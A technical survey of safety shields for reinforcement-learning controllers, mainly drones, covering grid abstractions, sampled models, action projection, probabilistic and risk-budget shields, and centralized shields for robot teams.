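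The last row is much worse because one period of braking takes off 2 m/s, which is a whole number of cells in the two finer grids but not in this one. Speeds from 4.5 to 6 m/s drop to between 2.5 and 4 m/s, and the upper part of that range falls in the cell from 3 to 4.5 m/s. The environment can then choose a speed of almost 4.5 m/s, which cancels half a metre per second of the braking. The same happens in the following periods.

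If the speed cells are wider than 2 m/s, braking no longer works in the model. Dividing this speed range into ten intervals would make each one 2.4 m/s wide. A drone that braked from 7.1 to 5.1 m/s would still be in the same cell, and the environment could then return it to 7.1. The drone could brake forever without slowing down, so with a fence at each end of the axis the winning region would be empty. Ten cells per variable is useful for comparing models but too coarse to produce a shield here.

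A shorter decision period does not necessarily help. With decisions every 0.1 seconds, coasting for one period covers only 0.5 m, but braking for one period changes the speed by only 0.4 m/s, so the speed cells can't be wider than that.

Another remedy is to change the coordinates by replacing d with the distance left after braking to a stop, which is d − v²/8 for a drone moving towards the fence. This quantity stays constant while the drone brakes, so the rounding errors no longer build up. With cells of 1 m/s and 0.5 m, the three distances fall to 3.125, 6.125 and 10.125 m. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) develops this idea and argues that many practical systems need it because an ordinary grid would be too large. However, the designer must find a suitable transformation. In two of the paper's three case studies it came from knowledge of the system, and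 in the third it took some engineering.

Away from obstacles, the drone's motion depends on its speed but not its position, so transitions only need to be computed for 24 speed cells and can then be shifted along the axis to give those for all 2,400 cells. *Optimized State Space Grids for Abstractions* (2017) shows how to choose cell shapes that minimize the expected number of transitions.

Enough such techniques together can make a very large grid workable. *Flexible Computational Pipelines for Robust Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2019) computes a controller for a simulated lunar lander with six variables, the same number as a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The grid has 256 × 256 × 64 × 64 × 32 × 16 cells, or about 137 billion. The program modelled the next value of each variable separately, used one long step in place of nine short ones, and coarsened the sets during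 the computation. It took 430.5 seconds to build the model and 4,194 seconds, about 70 minutes, to compute the controller. A 12-variable quadrotor with the same average resolution per variable would need about 137 billion squared, or roughly 2 × 10²², cells.

Corsi and colleagues needed 3 to 19 minutes to prepare the shields for their ground robot, using a model with only three variables, two for position and one for heading. The position cells were 0.10 m wide in the fastest case and 0.06 m in the slowest.

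### Transitions from samples

Computing a sound set of outcomes is slow for systems with complicated dynamics, and for some of them no algorithm can decide exactly which cells are reachable. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) replaces this computation with simulation. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden changes. In the paper's main example, a ball bounces on the ground and a player must keep it in the air, deciding every 0.1 seconds whether to hit it.

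For each cell and action, the program places n evenly spaced points along each dimension of the cell, or nᵏ points for k variables. It simulates one period from each point and adds a transition to every cell in which a run ends. If the outcome is random, it can sample the random value as an extra dimension or use the worst value if that is known. It then solves the game in the usual way.

A sampled model may lack transitions that can happen, whereas a sound model includes all of them and possibly some that never happen. If a missing transition leads to a lost state, the shield can allow the action that causes it and may then have no safe action left. For a drone that brakes in still air, sampling the corners of each cell would be enough, because the highest speed and the shortest distance always give the worst outcome. For the ball, two neighbouring starting points can have very different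 outcomes if only one leads to a bounce within the period.

To measure the gaps, Brorholt and colleagues drew 100 million random states of the ball and checked whether the model contained the transition that followed each one. Three points per dimension were enough for more than 99% accuracy with cells up to 1 unit wide. They then tested the shields with a player that acted at random, since a trained one might rarely do anything unsafe. With 900,000 cells, they found an unsafe run when they used two points per dimension, but none in a million runs when they used four.

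On a grid of 3.6 million cells, the program took 19 minutes when it sampled four points per dimension, whereas a sound computation with the reachability tool JuliaReach took 41 hours. On the coarser grid, JuliaReach could not prove that any shield existed. In a car-following problem, which resembles the braking drone except that the car in front also moves, the program took between 13 and 36 minutes on grids of 1.5 million cells.

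A million runs without a violation suggest, with 99% confidence, that fewer than about five runs in a million are unsafe. But this figure applies only to the player used in the test. A learned policy is trained to maximize reward, so if a gap in the model allows a shortcut, the policy may take it repeatedly, while a random player would rarely find it. The simulator must also describe the real vehicle correctly, as any sound model must. Sampling therefore suits early design, when the grid changes often, better than a final safety case.

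### Making the shield small enough to carry

A table with millions of cells takes up a lot of memory on a small drone. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that builds sampled shields automatically and compresses them. Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so the tool merges them into larger boxes and stores the boxes as a decision tree. Each branch compares one variable with a number, and each leaf lists the allowed actions. The compressed shield allows exactly the same actions as the original.

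| Model | Cells | Time to build the shield | Boxes after merging | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s | 2,972 | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s | 571 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 82 s | 60 | 1.5 s |

Half of the ball's cells represent a ball that has already stopped, so they were easy to merge. Replacing the ball's height with its mechanical energy as a grid coordinate saved even more. The grid then needed 1,300 cells, the shield took 5 seconds to build, and merging left 79 boxes.

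The drawback of this automation is that Coshy samples random outcomes instead of looking for the worst one. It repeats each simulation a set number of times, so the model could easily miss a rare strong gust. The shields had no violations in 10,000 test runs per model, which is a weaker test than the million runs of 2023.

Two of the tool's settings need care with a drone. The first is which variables to leave out of the grid, because the tool fixes these at their initial values. If the user left out the battery voltage, every simulated drone would brake with a full battery. The second is how to treat a run that leaves the grid. By default the tool reports an error. Counting the run as safe makes the shield more permissive, but a drone that has exceeded the highest speed in the model may be unable to stop. For a speed limit, it is therefore sensible to count leaving the grid as unsafe.

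### Correcting the action without a grid

Some methods keep the state continuous and check only what can happen from the drone's current state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski et al., 2022) computes the reachable set for all available actions at once and represents it as a polynomial zonotope, a shape described by a centre plus polynomial terms in factors between −1 and 1. Some of these factors also determine the action, so the shield can trace each part of the reachable set back to the actions that lead there. It removes the actions that could lead into an obstacle and picks the remaining action closest to the policy's choice.

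If the drone starts at 5 m/s and accelerates at 4α m/s², with α between −1 and 1, it covers 2.5 + 0.5α metres in 0.5 seconds, plus or minus, for example, 0.05 m of noise. If the fence is 2.7 m away, α can be at most 0.3. When the policy outputs the full 4 m/s², the shield would reduce it to 1.2 m/s².

That correction keeps the drone inside the fence for half a second, but by then it is flying at 5.6 m/s with no room to stop. Kochdumper and colleagues acknowledge that their basic method guarantees safety only up to its planning horizon. To extend the guarantee, the designer can add a fail-safe planner or require every plan to end with the drone stopped in a safe place. A safety game needs neither, because its winning region contains only states from which the drone can be kept safe indefinitely.

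The method was tested on a simulated 27-gram quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The model has six variables, enough to make a grid hard to use, and the policy sets the thrust of the two rotor pairs. The shield looked 0.5 seconds ahead and replanned every 0.02 seconds. Finding the closest safe action took 4 milliseconds on average on a desktop-class processor. The program had computed 256 reachable sets in advance, a number that can itself grow exponentially with the number of variables.

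The drone had to follow a path that ran partly through a forbidden region, so good tracking conflicted with safety. Kochdumper and colleagues trained one policy without a safety measure, one with a penalty for violations and one with the shield. The unprotected and shielded policies both converged after 400,000 training steps, while the policy with the penalty needed 2 million. Only the shielded policy had no violations during training. After training, the policy with the penalty still entered the forbidden region. Adding the shield to the unprotected policy after training kept the drone out of the region, but it flew less smoothly than with the policy trained with the shield.

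In a second test, a quadrotor flew through 100 simulated tunnels, each 100 metres long and filled with boxes. This shield used a simplified model of the flight path and left tracking to a low-level controller. It planned 3 seconds ahead, including the time needed to stop. It changed the policy's command in 5,078 of 5,760 steps (88%), so it largely determined how the drone flew. The changes averaged 1.13 m/s, compared with 1.22 m/s for an earlier method that searches for safe actions by random sampling. The only real vehicle in the study was a model racing car, for which each correction took 0.14 seconds.

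### Rules over real numbers

Action projection works with regions to avoid and has no automaton to count steps. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the rules in temporal logic but lets them contain real numbers, such as distances and speeds. Before deployment, a program checks that the rules are realizable, meaning that for every observation and every safe history, some action satisfies them. The shield is post-posed and replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one.

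The rule "stay inside the fence" fails this check if the possible observations include a drone 1 metre from the fence and flying towards it at 5 m/s, because no action can prevent the crossing. The designer would have to rule out such observations or write the stopping distance into the rule. Solving a grid-based game identifies such states automatically.

Rules that refer to earlier steps can also keep the check from ever finishing. Kim and colleagues solve this problem for rules whose relevant future values follow exactly from the current state and action. One example is "do not return to the same region within i steps", which they use to stop a robot from going round in circles. The robot's motion has to be deterministic, so the method does not cover a drone in unpredictable wind. They tested the shield on a ground robot with a laser scanner and on simulated particles that share a space.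 Without a shield, the ground robot's policy reached its target in 98.1% of runs and collided in 1.2%, and training never brought the collision rate down to zero.

### Offering the policy only certified controllers

The shield is unnecessary if every action the policy can choose is safe. Tsai and colleagues give the policy a library of 81 feedback controllers for hovering, which differ in how strongly they react to errors. Every 0.1 seconds, the policy picks which controller flies the drone.

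The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which shrinks as the drone approaches its reference path. Let z be the vector of tracking errors, and let V(z) = zᵀPz for a positive definite matrix P. If controller i produces the error dynamics ż = Aᵢz, then V decreases whenever AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ≤ −Q for some positive definite Q. The moving reference path adds a bounded disturbance, so V may grow when z is near zero, but not at the edge of a sufficiently large region V(z) ≤ ρ. If the same P satisfies this inequality for all 81 controllers, the drone stays in this region however the policy switches between them, so the region acts like a winning region in which every action is allowed.

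Because the controllers share one P, the safety proof also covers switching between them. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026), an earlier version by the same group, gave each controller its own Lyapunov function. That shows that each controller is safe when used alone, but the quantity that one controller reduces may grow under the next, so the proof did not cover switching. All 40 test flights with each policy still stayed safe, even when the policy picked controllers at random.

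The newer version includes a comparison with a second library, whose 81 controllers are all stable individually but for which the program found no common P. Both libraries worked under normal conditions in simulation. When the sensor readings arrived 60 milliseconds late, the certified library stayed safe in every run and the second library in only 2%. At 100 milliseconds, no policy stayed safe. The difference at 60 milliseconds does not show that the certificate protects against delay, because its assumptions exclude delay and the second library also contained more aggressive controllers, which usually tolerate delay less well.

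Within the certified library, learning could only improve performance. The trained policy had an average hover error of 10.9 millimetres, compared with 13.3 millimetres for a fixed controller from the middle of the library. "Safe" here means that the tracking errors stay within set bounds. The certificate does not account for fences or other aircraft, so it protects the drone from hitting them only if the reference path stays far enough away.

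A certified library could, however, provide the bound on tracking error that a grid model needs. A shield would check waypoints or velocities on a small grid, with its fences moved inwards by the certified bound, and the library would keep the drone within that distance of the path. The bound would hold only for paths as smooth as the proof assumes, so the shield would also have to rule out abrupt changes of command.

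## Shielding against wind and other random disturbances

The finite models described so far list the moves that wind can cause, but not how likely each one is. To shield a drone outdoors, a designer can assume a maximum gust strength and solve the safety game against the worst wind within that limit. The designer can instead give each gust a probability and accept a small risk that the drone breaks the rule.

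### A limit on gusts or a probability for each

The drone from the earlier example brakes at 4 m/s² and needs 3.125 m to stop from 5 m/s in still air. If gusts can accelerate it towards the fence by up to 2 m/s², only 2 m/s² of braking is guaranteed, and the stopping distance doubles to 6.25 m. With gusts of up to 3 m/s², the stopping distance is 12.5 m. If gusts can exceed 4 m/s², the winning region is empty.

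Real gusts have no obvious maximum, so it is hard to choose an upper bound on their strength. A probability model avoids this choice because it can include very strong gusts as rare events. The safety rule then limits risk, for example by requiring that the drone cross the fence in at most 1% of flights.

### The usual probabilistic shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) introduced probabilistic shields for problems where there may be no policy that can rule out a violation. The definition used here, from *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), compares each action with the safest one available.

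The computation works backwards, like the solution of a safety game. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability with which any policy can stay safe for k more steps from state s. V₀(s) is 1 if s is safe, and Vₖ(s) is always 0 in an error state. For all other states:

Qₖ(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) Vₖ₋₁(s′), summed over all next states s′

Vₖ(s) = the largest Qₖ(s, a) over all actions a

Qₖ(s, a) is the probability of staying safe if the drone takes action a now and flies as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows a if Qₖ(s, a) ≥ λVₖ(s), where λ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose a drone beside a wall has a 99% chance of staying safe if it flies north, 95% if it flies east and 93% if it hovers. With λ = 0.95, an action must have at least a 0.95 × 99%, or about 94%, chance of keeping the drone safe, so the shield blocks only hovering.

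A designer can also use an absolute threshold, Qₖ(s, a) ≥ λ, which Cano Córdoba points out is stricter in dangerous states. If λ is 0.6 and the best action has a Qₖ of 0.75, the relative threshold allows actions down to 0.45, but the absolute one requires at least 0.6. However, an absolute threshold sometimes allows no action at all, and the shield must then fall back on the safest one.

Jansen and colleagues originally compared risks instead of chances of staying safe. Their shield allows an action if δ times its risk is at most the lowest risk among the available actions, so δ = 0.5 permits up to twice the lowest risk. If some action has zero risk, the shield blocks every action that carries any risk. Heck and colleagues found that the shield behaved this way in all their test models, whatever the value of δ.

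### Small risks add up

Limiting the risk of each step does not limit the risk of a whole flight. Suppose λ is 0.99 and the drone could always retreat to a perfectly safe place, but the policy keeps choosing actions with a 1% risk of a crash. The shield allows each of them, because Q is 0.99 and V is 1. After 100 steps, the chance of a crash is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At one decision every half second, 100 steps take only 50 seconds.

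The shield fails here because it evaluates each action as if the policy will fly as safely as possible from then on. It guarantees only that the probability of the drone still being safe after n steps is at least λⁿ times the highest probability achievable from the start. This guarantee also requires the shield to look ahead to the end of the flight.

Cano Córdoba constructs an example in which the total risk can come as close to 100% as desired. In a drone version, hovering beside a wall carries a 10% risk of a crash per step, while leaving is safe and permanently ends the risk. A shield with λ = 0.9 allows both actions. A drone that hovers with probability 0.99 at each step has about a 91% chance of crashing before it leaves.

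### No shield is both safe and fully permissive

One remedy is to limit the risk over the whole flight. Ideally, a shield would keep every policy within the limit and never interfere with a policy that already stays within it. An ordinary shield does both when the permitted risk is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can do both.

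The proof uses a small model with two branches. In a drone version, the wind carries the drone to the left or right of a building with equal probability. Each side has a safe detour and a shortcut with a 2% risk of a crash. The limit on total risk is 1%.

A policy that takes the shortcut on only one side, left or right, has a total risk of 1%, so it is safe. A policy that takes it on both sides has a risk of 2%, which exceeds the limit. When the drone is on the left and the policy chooses the shortcut, the shield can't determine whether the policy would also have taken it on the right. Blocking the shortcut on either side therefore interferes with a safe policy, but allowing it on both sides lets a policy exceed the limit.

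Heck and colleagues therefore propose shields that relax one of the two requirements:

- The optimistic shield adds up the risks on the path the drone has flown, as if the policy would have taken no risks elsewhere. It never interferes with a safe policy, but here it allows both shortcuts.
- The pessimistic shield calculates as if the policy would have taken the greatest possible risks elsewhere. It always respects the limit, but here it blocks both shortcuts.
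- A saturated shield settles the matter in advance, for instance by opening only the left shortcut. It respects the limit, and it could not allow any further policy without breaking it.

Saturated shields always exist, but Heck and colleagues have no algorithm that computes one directly, so they approach one step by step. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a log of the policy's choices and add each one if the worst policy the shield would then allow still respects the limit. The order matters because choices added early use up risk that might have been better used on later ones.

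This construction can also run online, updating after each flight. Updating during a flight would break the guarantee, because the shield would open the left shortcut whenever the drone was on the left and the right one whenever it was on the right.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on two grid worlds in which a drone makes deliveries and may crash into other drones in one zone. The smaller grid has 1,859 states and the larger about 87,000. The table gives results for a policy trained without regard to safety. Without a shield, this policy crashed in 24% of runs on the small grid and 91% on the large one. Each entry shows the crash risk under the shield and then the share of the policy's choices that the shield allowed. The per-step shield is a variant of the one by Jansen and colleagues that limits the added risk instead of the risk ratio.

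| Grid | Limit on total risk | Ordinary shield | Per-step shield | Shield built online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 8 | 5% | 0%, 21% | 0.1%, 21% | 4.9%, 25% |
| 13 × 8 | 20% | 0%, 21% | 24%, about 100% | 16%, 54% |
| 21 × 15 | 5% | 0%, 16% | 0%, 16% | 5%, 25% |
| 21 × 15 | 20% | 0%, 16% | 14%, 92% | 20%, 73% |

On the small grid, the per-step shield either blocked nearly everything an ordinary shield blocks or had no effect. The online shield used most of the permitted risk without exceeding it. It could check at least 700 choices per second on a server processor, fast enough for waypoint commands, but needed up to 432 megabytes of memory. The shields also used the exact probabilities of the grid worlds, which nobody has for real wind.

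### Wind whose statistics are uncertain

Designers have to estimate wind probabilities from test flights or weather data. In a drone example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026), historical records give a distribution of wind speed, direction, turbulence and gust frequency, but local conditions shift during the flight, so the actual distribution differs from the recorded one.

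An interval Markov decision process gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each transition, instead of a single value. A robust Markov decision process is more general and gives each state and action a set of possible distributions. In both, the shield treats the wind as random but computes risks for the worst distribution that the model allows.

The width of the intervals depends on the number of samples and the statistical method. Suppose a designer measures 1,000 gusts and 10 would have pushed the drone into a wall. At 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, a simple general bound, gives an interval from 0 to about 6%, while the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution, gives roughly 0.4% to 2.1%. Since crashes should be rare, the choice of method can determine whether a shield exists. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise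 via Formal Abstractions* (2023) also reports that Hoeffding's intervals are poor for probabilities close to 0 or 1.

*Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2021) builds an interval model directly from samples of the disturbance. It doesn't assume a normal distribution, which, according to the paper, is a poor approximation for a drone in turbulence. One set of samples is enough for the whole grid, because the program can shift the samples to each action's target point. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most β × (number of actions) × (number of states), where β is the permitted error for one interval. With 1,000 actions and 1,000 states, β = 10⁻⁹ keeps this chance to at most 0.1%. If the lower bound on the probability of success is too low but the upper bound is high enough, the program collects more samples and tries again.

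*Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions* (2023) describes simulations in which a drone had to reach a goal under turbulence, using a controller built from an abstract model of its dynamics. The drone took a short, narrow path in light turbulence and a longer, safer one in heavy turbulence. The controller planned the whole flight rather than shielding a learned policy, but a shield could use the same model.

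The main weakness of sampling is that it can miss rare gusts. If a gust has a 0.1% chance of occurring in each sample, there is a 37% chance that it appears in none of 1,000 samples. The 2023 method treats a transition as impossible if no sample produced it. For linear systems, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the known dynamics to determine which transitions exist and the samples only to estimate their probabilities. *Data-Driven Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Disturbances* (2024) handles nonlinear systems by adding a set of distributions around the sampled one to the intervals that cover grid rounding.

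### A shield with a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn such models into shields that limit the total risk. Their shield keeps a violation budget y, which starts at the permitted risk for the whole flight. With every action, the policy also assigns a budget to each state that may come next. The shield checks two conditions:

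1. Each next state gets at least the lowest risk achievable from there under the worst distribution.
2. The expected next budget is no greater than y, again under the worst distribution.

In the example with the two shortcuts, the policy starts with a budget of 1%. It can assign 2% to the left side and nothing to the right, since the average is 1%. It may then take the left shortcut but not the right one. If the wind statistics are uncertain and the chance of drifting left is between 40% and 60%, the policy can assign the left side at most 1%/0.6, or about 1.67%. It may then take the left shortcut with probability at most 5/6.

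Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield admits is safe and that, under some conditions, the shield admits every safe policy. This is compatible with the impossibility proof by Heck and colleagues, because here the policy must specify in advance how it will divide the risk between branches. A shield that receives only the chosen actions does not have this information.

The second half of the result usually does not hold for a real drone, because it requires the sequence of cells and actions to determine the drone's exact states, and a grid cell contains many positions. The safety guarantee still holds on a grid if the sets of distributions cover every position in each cell.

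The tests used a media-streaming problem, a grid world and Pac-Man, but no drones. Shields built from single estimates of the probabilities often broke the limit when samples were few. The robust shields stayed within it, but with too little data the uncertainty was sometimes so large that no shield existed. The proof is stronger evidence than the tests, because each measurement of safety used only 15 episodes and three training runs.

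### Learning the probabilities during training

The robust shield needs its samples before training starts. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the intervals while the policy learns and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. The designer has to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

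The shield normally allows an action if its risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. The shield can use either the upper end of an action's risk interval, which makes it robust, or the lower end, which makes it optimistic. For example, if the risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

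A robust shield can make it hard to collect data showing that an action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the learner ignore the shield in 5% of steps and pick any action at random. When they restricted these random choices to actions the shield allowed, the learner tended to settle on the first acceptable route. Unshielded exploration would leave a real drone unprotected just when its policy is least predictable, so this exploration should be done in a simulator.

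The shield reduced unsafe episodes in one task but not in another. In a simulated flight past a gravity well, the final policies were unsafe in about 4% of episodes, compared with 99% without a shield. In an aircraft task where the pilot has to keep a vertical distance from another plane that changes altitude at random, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe with the adaptive shield and 7.3% without it. The learner had found a mediocre route early on, and its frequent visits narrowed the intervals there. The shield then kept it on this route because it estimated a higher risk for less familiar ones.

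### A quadrotor that tracks a ground vehicle

*Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Cao and colleagues, 2022) tested a related design, Safe-visor, on a real quadrotor. A supervisor checks each command from a learned controller, and a safety advisor supplies a replacement if the supervisor rejects it. Unlike the Crazyflie filters, Safe-visor solves a game on a finite model combined with an automaton.

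The quadrotor had to stay above a moving vehicle for one minute, with a decision every 0.1 seconds. Zhong and colleagues used feedback linearization to treat the north and east axes separately. Each axis has two variables, the position and velocity of the quadrotor relative to the vehicle. They modeled the vehicle as an opponent that can accelerate by up to 0.6 m/s², while the quadrotor can accelerate by up to 2.5 m/s². They modeled all other disturbances as random, with a normal distribution fitted to trial flights.

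The quadrotor had to stay within 0.5 m of the vehicle on both axes. On the north axis, whenever it came within 0.3 m, it also had to stay within 0.4 m at the next step and 0.45 m at the one after. The grid for each axis covers 1 m of position and 0.8 m/s of velocity in cells of 0.02 m by 0.02 m/s, so it has only 2,000 cells.

For each command, the supervisor first checks that the finite model can still follow the real quadrotor closely enough. It then estimates the risk for the whole minute as 1 − C₁C₂. C₁ is a lower bound on the probability that the flight so far has been safe, calculated from the commands already given. C₂ is the probability that the rest of the flight will be safe if the quadrotor executes this command and the safety advisor then takes over. The supervisor accepts the command if the estimated risk is at most 1%. Because C₁ accounts for the risk from earlier commands, this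 limits the total risk on each axis to 1% and the risk of breaking either rule to 2%.

In 100,000 simulated runs with random commands, the quadrotor never broke a rule when it used the Safe-visor, but broke one in every run without it. The supervisor accepted about 70% of the commands. The permitted violation rate was 1%, so zero violations suggest that the estimates are very cautious, although the simulated vehicle moved at random rather than as a worst-case opponent would.

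In the real flight, a controller trained by reinforcement learning chose the target positions. Without the Safe-visor, the quadrotor left the permitted range on the north axis. With it, the quadrotor stayed inside, but the supervisor accepted only 8% of the controller's commands on the north axis and 2.5% on the east axis, so the safety advisor issued almost all the commands. Zhong and colleagues explain that the learned controller performed worse on the real vehicle because the model used in training did not match the vehicle. Each check took about 4 milliseconds on average on a ground computer, and a motion capture system supplied the position. The flight shows that such a shield can run in real time, but it gives little evidence about outdoor wind or about how useful a well-trained policy would remain under the shield.

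### Choosing the threshold and the horizon

The designer should start with the acceptable risk for a whole flight. A ten-minute flight with a decision every half second has 1,200 steps, so keeping the total risk below 1% with a per-step shield requires λ to be at least 0.99^(1/1200), or about 0.99999. λ must be even higher if the safest policy itself carries some risk. A shield this strict allows little besides the safest action in each state. A limit on total risk over the whole flight is usually better, because the policy can concentrate its risk in the few places where it gains most.

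The horizon k must be long enough to include delayed dangers. Brorholt and colleagues tested this in a task with two roads of 100 steps each, one safe and the other more rewarding but risky. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the policies took the risky road and 40% of episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps, none were. In the gravity task, a longer horizon made the policy safer but much less successful:

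| Horizon in steps | Unsafe episodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

The horizon should cover at least the time a drone needs to brake or leave a narrow passage, and ideally the rest of the flight. With an unlimited horizon, the relative threshold can end up allowing every action. If every state carries some small risk from gusts, the probability of staying safe forever is zero whatever the drone does, so the threshold only compares zero with zero.

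### Signs of a wrong wind model

Errors in a wind model often show in the flight log before they cause a violation. After each step, the software can compare the drone's actual move with the model's prediction. A move that the model rules out is an immediate warning. Other errors show only over many steps. For example, if the model predicts a push of more than half a metre in 1% of steps, 200 steps should contain about two such pushes. If gusts are independent, eight or more would occur by chance in only about one in a thousand logs of that length.

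Zhong and colleagues make the common assumption that random disturbances are independent from step to step, but real gusts often last longer than one step. If a strong push has a 10% chance in each half second, six in a row have a one-in-a-million chance under this assumption. If real gusts last three seconds, six in a row are common, and the drone may drift much further than the model predicts. Long runs of prediction errors in the same direction reveal this problem, even when the average number of pushes is correct. The designer can add the current wind to the state, but this makes the grid larger.

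If the model exaggerates the wind, the shield intervenes often in calm air, falls back on the safest action or keeps the drone away from passages it could fly through easily. A badly trained policy also causes frequent interventions. Comparing the drone's predicted and actual moves can distinguish the two causes, because the comparison doesn't depend on whether the policy chose well.

If the disturbances logged in flight don't match the model, the drone should switch to a shield computed in advance for stronger wind, provided its current state is safe enough under that shield. Otherwise, it should land. The model can be refitted to the latest gusts once the drone is on the ground.

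## One shield for the whole team

A shield for one drone treats every other aircraft as part of the environment and assumes worst-case behavior from it. This is needlessly cautious for drones on the same team, because the designer can shield the others' commands too. A centralized shield is a single shield that monitors all the robots and checks their joint action. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) introduced it for robots that learn together.

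### The joint safety game

The designer builds and solves the safety game the same way as for one robot, except that the whole team acts as one player. In each step, the environment picks an observation that summarizes the positions of all the robots, such as the distances between them, and the team responds with a joint action.

The model can be coarse. For a search-and-rescue team, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest building it from low-resolution satellite images. These are enough to work out where a violation could happen but not to plan the mission, so the robots still have to learn the details.

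During operation, the shield receives the joint action (a₁, …, aₙ) that the robots' policies chose. If this joint action could take the team out of the winning region, the shield replaces it with a safe one that changes as few robots' actions as possible. With four robots and five actions each, 16 joint actions differ from the original in one robot's action and 96 differ in two, so the shield uses one of the 96 only if none of the 16 is safe. During training, each robot whose action the shield changed receives a fixed penalty. The safety proof is the same induction as for one robot, with joint actions in place of single ones.

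This shield is post-posed, as it must be when robots choose their actions separately. Suppose either of two drones may enter a doorway, but not both at once. A pre-posed shield would give each drone a list of allowed actions, and if "enter" were on both lists, both drones could enter at the same time. A pre-posed shield can offer all the safe joint actions only if one policy chooses for the whole team or the robots choose in turn.

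### Two robots in a corridor

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues illustrate the method with a corridor of six cells in a row. A blue robot is in cell 3 and an orange robot in cell 4, and each can move left, move right or stay. The shield observes only d, the number of blue's cell minus the number of orange's, which is −1 here. The nine joint actions have these results:

| | Orange moves left | Orange stays | Orange moves right |
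|---|---|---|---|
| Blue moves left | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Blue stays | Both in cell 3 | Safe | Safe |
| Blue moves right | They swap places | Both in cell 4 | Safe |

The rule forbids d = 0, the three unsafe joint actions in the table, and their mirror images for d = 1. It has to list the swap separately because a swap changes d from −1 to 1 without d ever being 0. Solving the game also reveals an unsafe joint action that the rule does not list. At d = −2, if blue moves right and orange moves left, both end up in the cell between them.

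Suppose the policies choose (stay, left), with blue's action listed first. The shield corrects this to (stay, stay) and gives orange a penalty of −1. Correcting to (stay, right) or (left, left) would also change only one action, so all three tie on the fewest-changes criterion. A good reason to prefer (stay, stay) is that orange only waits, while the other two corrections make one robot back away.

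The criterion gives an odder result for (right, left). Stopping both robots changes two actions, while (left, left) and (right, right) each change only one, so the shield would make one robot retreat in front of the other.

However, if blue is in cell 1 and a move into the wall leaves it there, (left, left) causes a collision. A model that contains only the distance cannot represent the difference between this case and d = −1 in the middle of the corridor, so to be sound it must treat (left, left) and (right, right) as unsafe everywhere at d = −1. The shield then has to change both actions when the policies choose (right, left).

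### Whose action to override

Bharadwaj, Bloem and Dimitrova (2019), in *Synthesis of minimum-cost shields for multi-agent systems*, had already proposed a more general way to choose between corrections, which is to give each one a cost. A simple cost function adds up a weight wᵢ for every robot i whose action the shield changes:

c(a, ā) = Σ wᵢ, summed over all robots i with āᵢ ≠ aᵢ

Here a is the original joint action and ā is the correction. If every weight is 1, the cost is the number of changed actions. Equal weights are often unsuitable, and Cano Córdoba considers it a drawback that the usual minimal-interference criterion gives every intervention the same importance. If orange is carrying a heavy load, the designer might give it a weight of 3 and blue a weight of 1. In the middle of the corridor, (stay, stay) then has a cost of 3 and (left, left) has a cost of 1, so blue makes way.

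The correction that interferes least at one step may lead to more interference over a whole flight. Suppose blue hovers in open space for ten steps while orange's policy keeps directing orange straight through blue's cell. Holding orange back takes ten interventions, but moving blue aside may take only one. Choosing the second option requires an assumption about which actions the policies will choose next, so Bharadwaj and colleagues synthesize their shields under stated assumptions about the team.

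Costs can also cover performance. *Shield Synthesis for AI* (Könighofer, 2019) describes a shield for a learned traffic-light controller that combines a cost for long queues with a cost of 1 for each intervention, weighted by λ and 1 − λ. The shield minimizes the combined cost over the long run. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) balances the same two kinds of cost in a Markov decision process. Such a shield may intervene because the policy is performing badly, even when no violation is near. A drone team could use one to prevent queues at a landing pad, but the designer should keep the safety rule as a hard limit and use costs only to choose among safe joint actions.

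A shield that always breaks ties by overriding the same robot could stop that robot from ever reaching its target. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also synthesize fair shields, which Könighofer describes as shields that do not keep interfering with the same robot. To alternate between two robots, the shield must store which one it overrode last, which enlarges the game. Strict alternation is also impossible in some states. When blue is in cell 1 and orange tries to move in from cell 2, blue has nowhere to go, so the shield must stop orange even if it also overrode orange last time.

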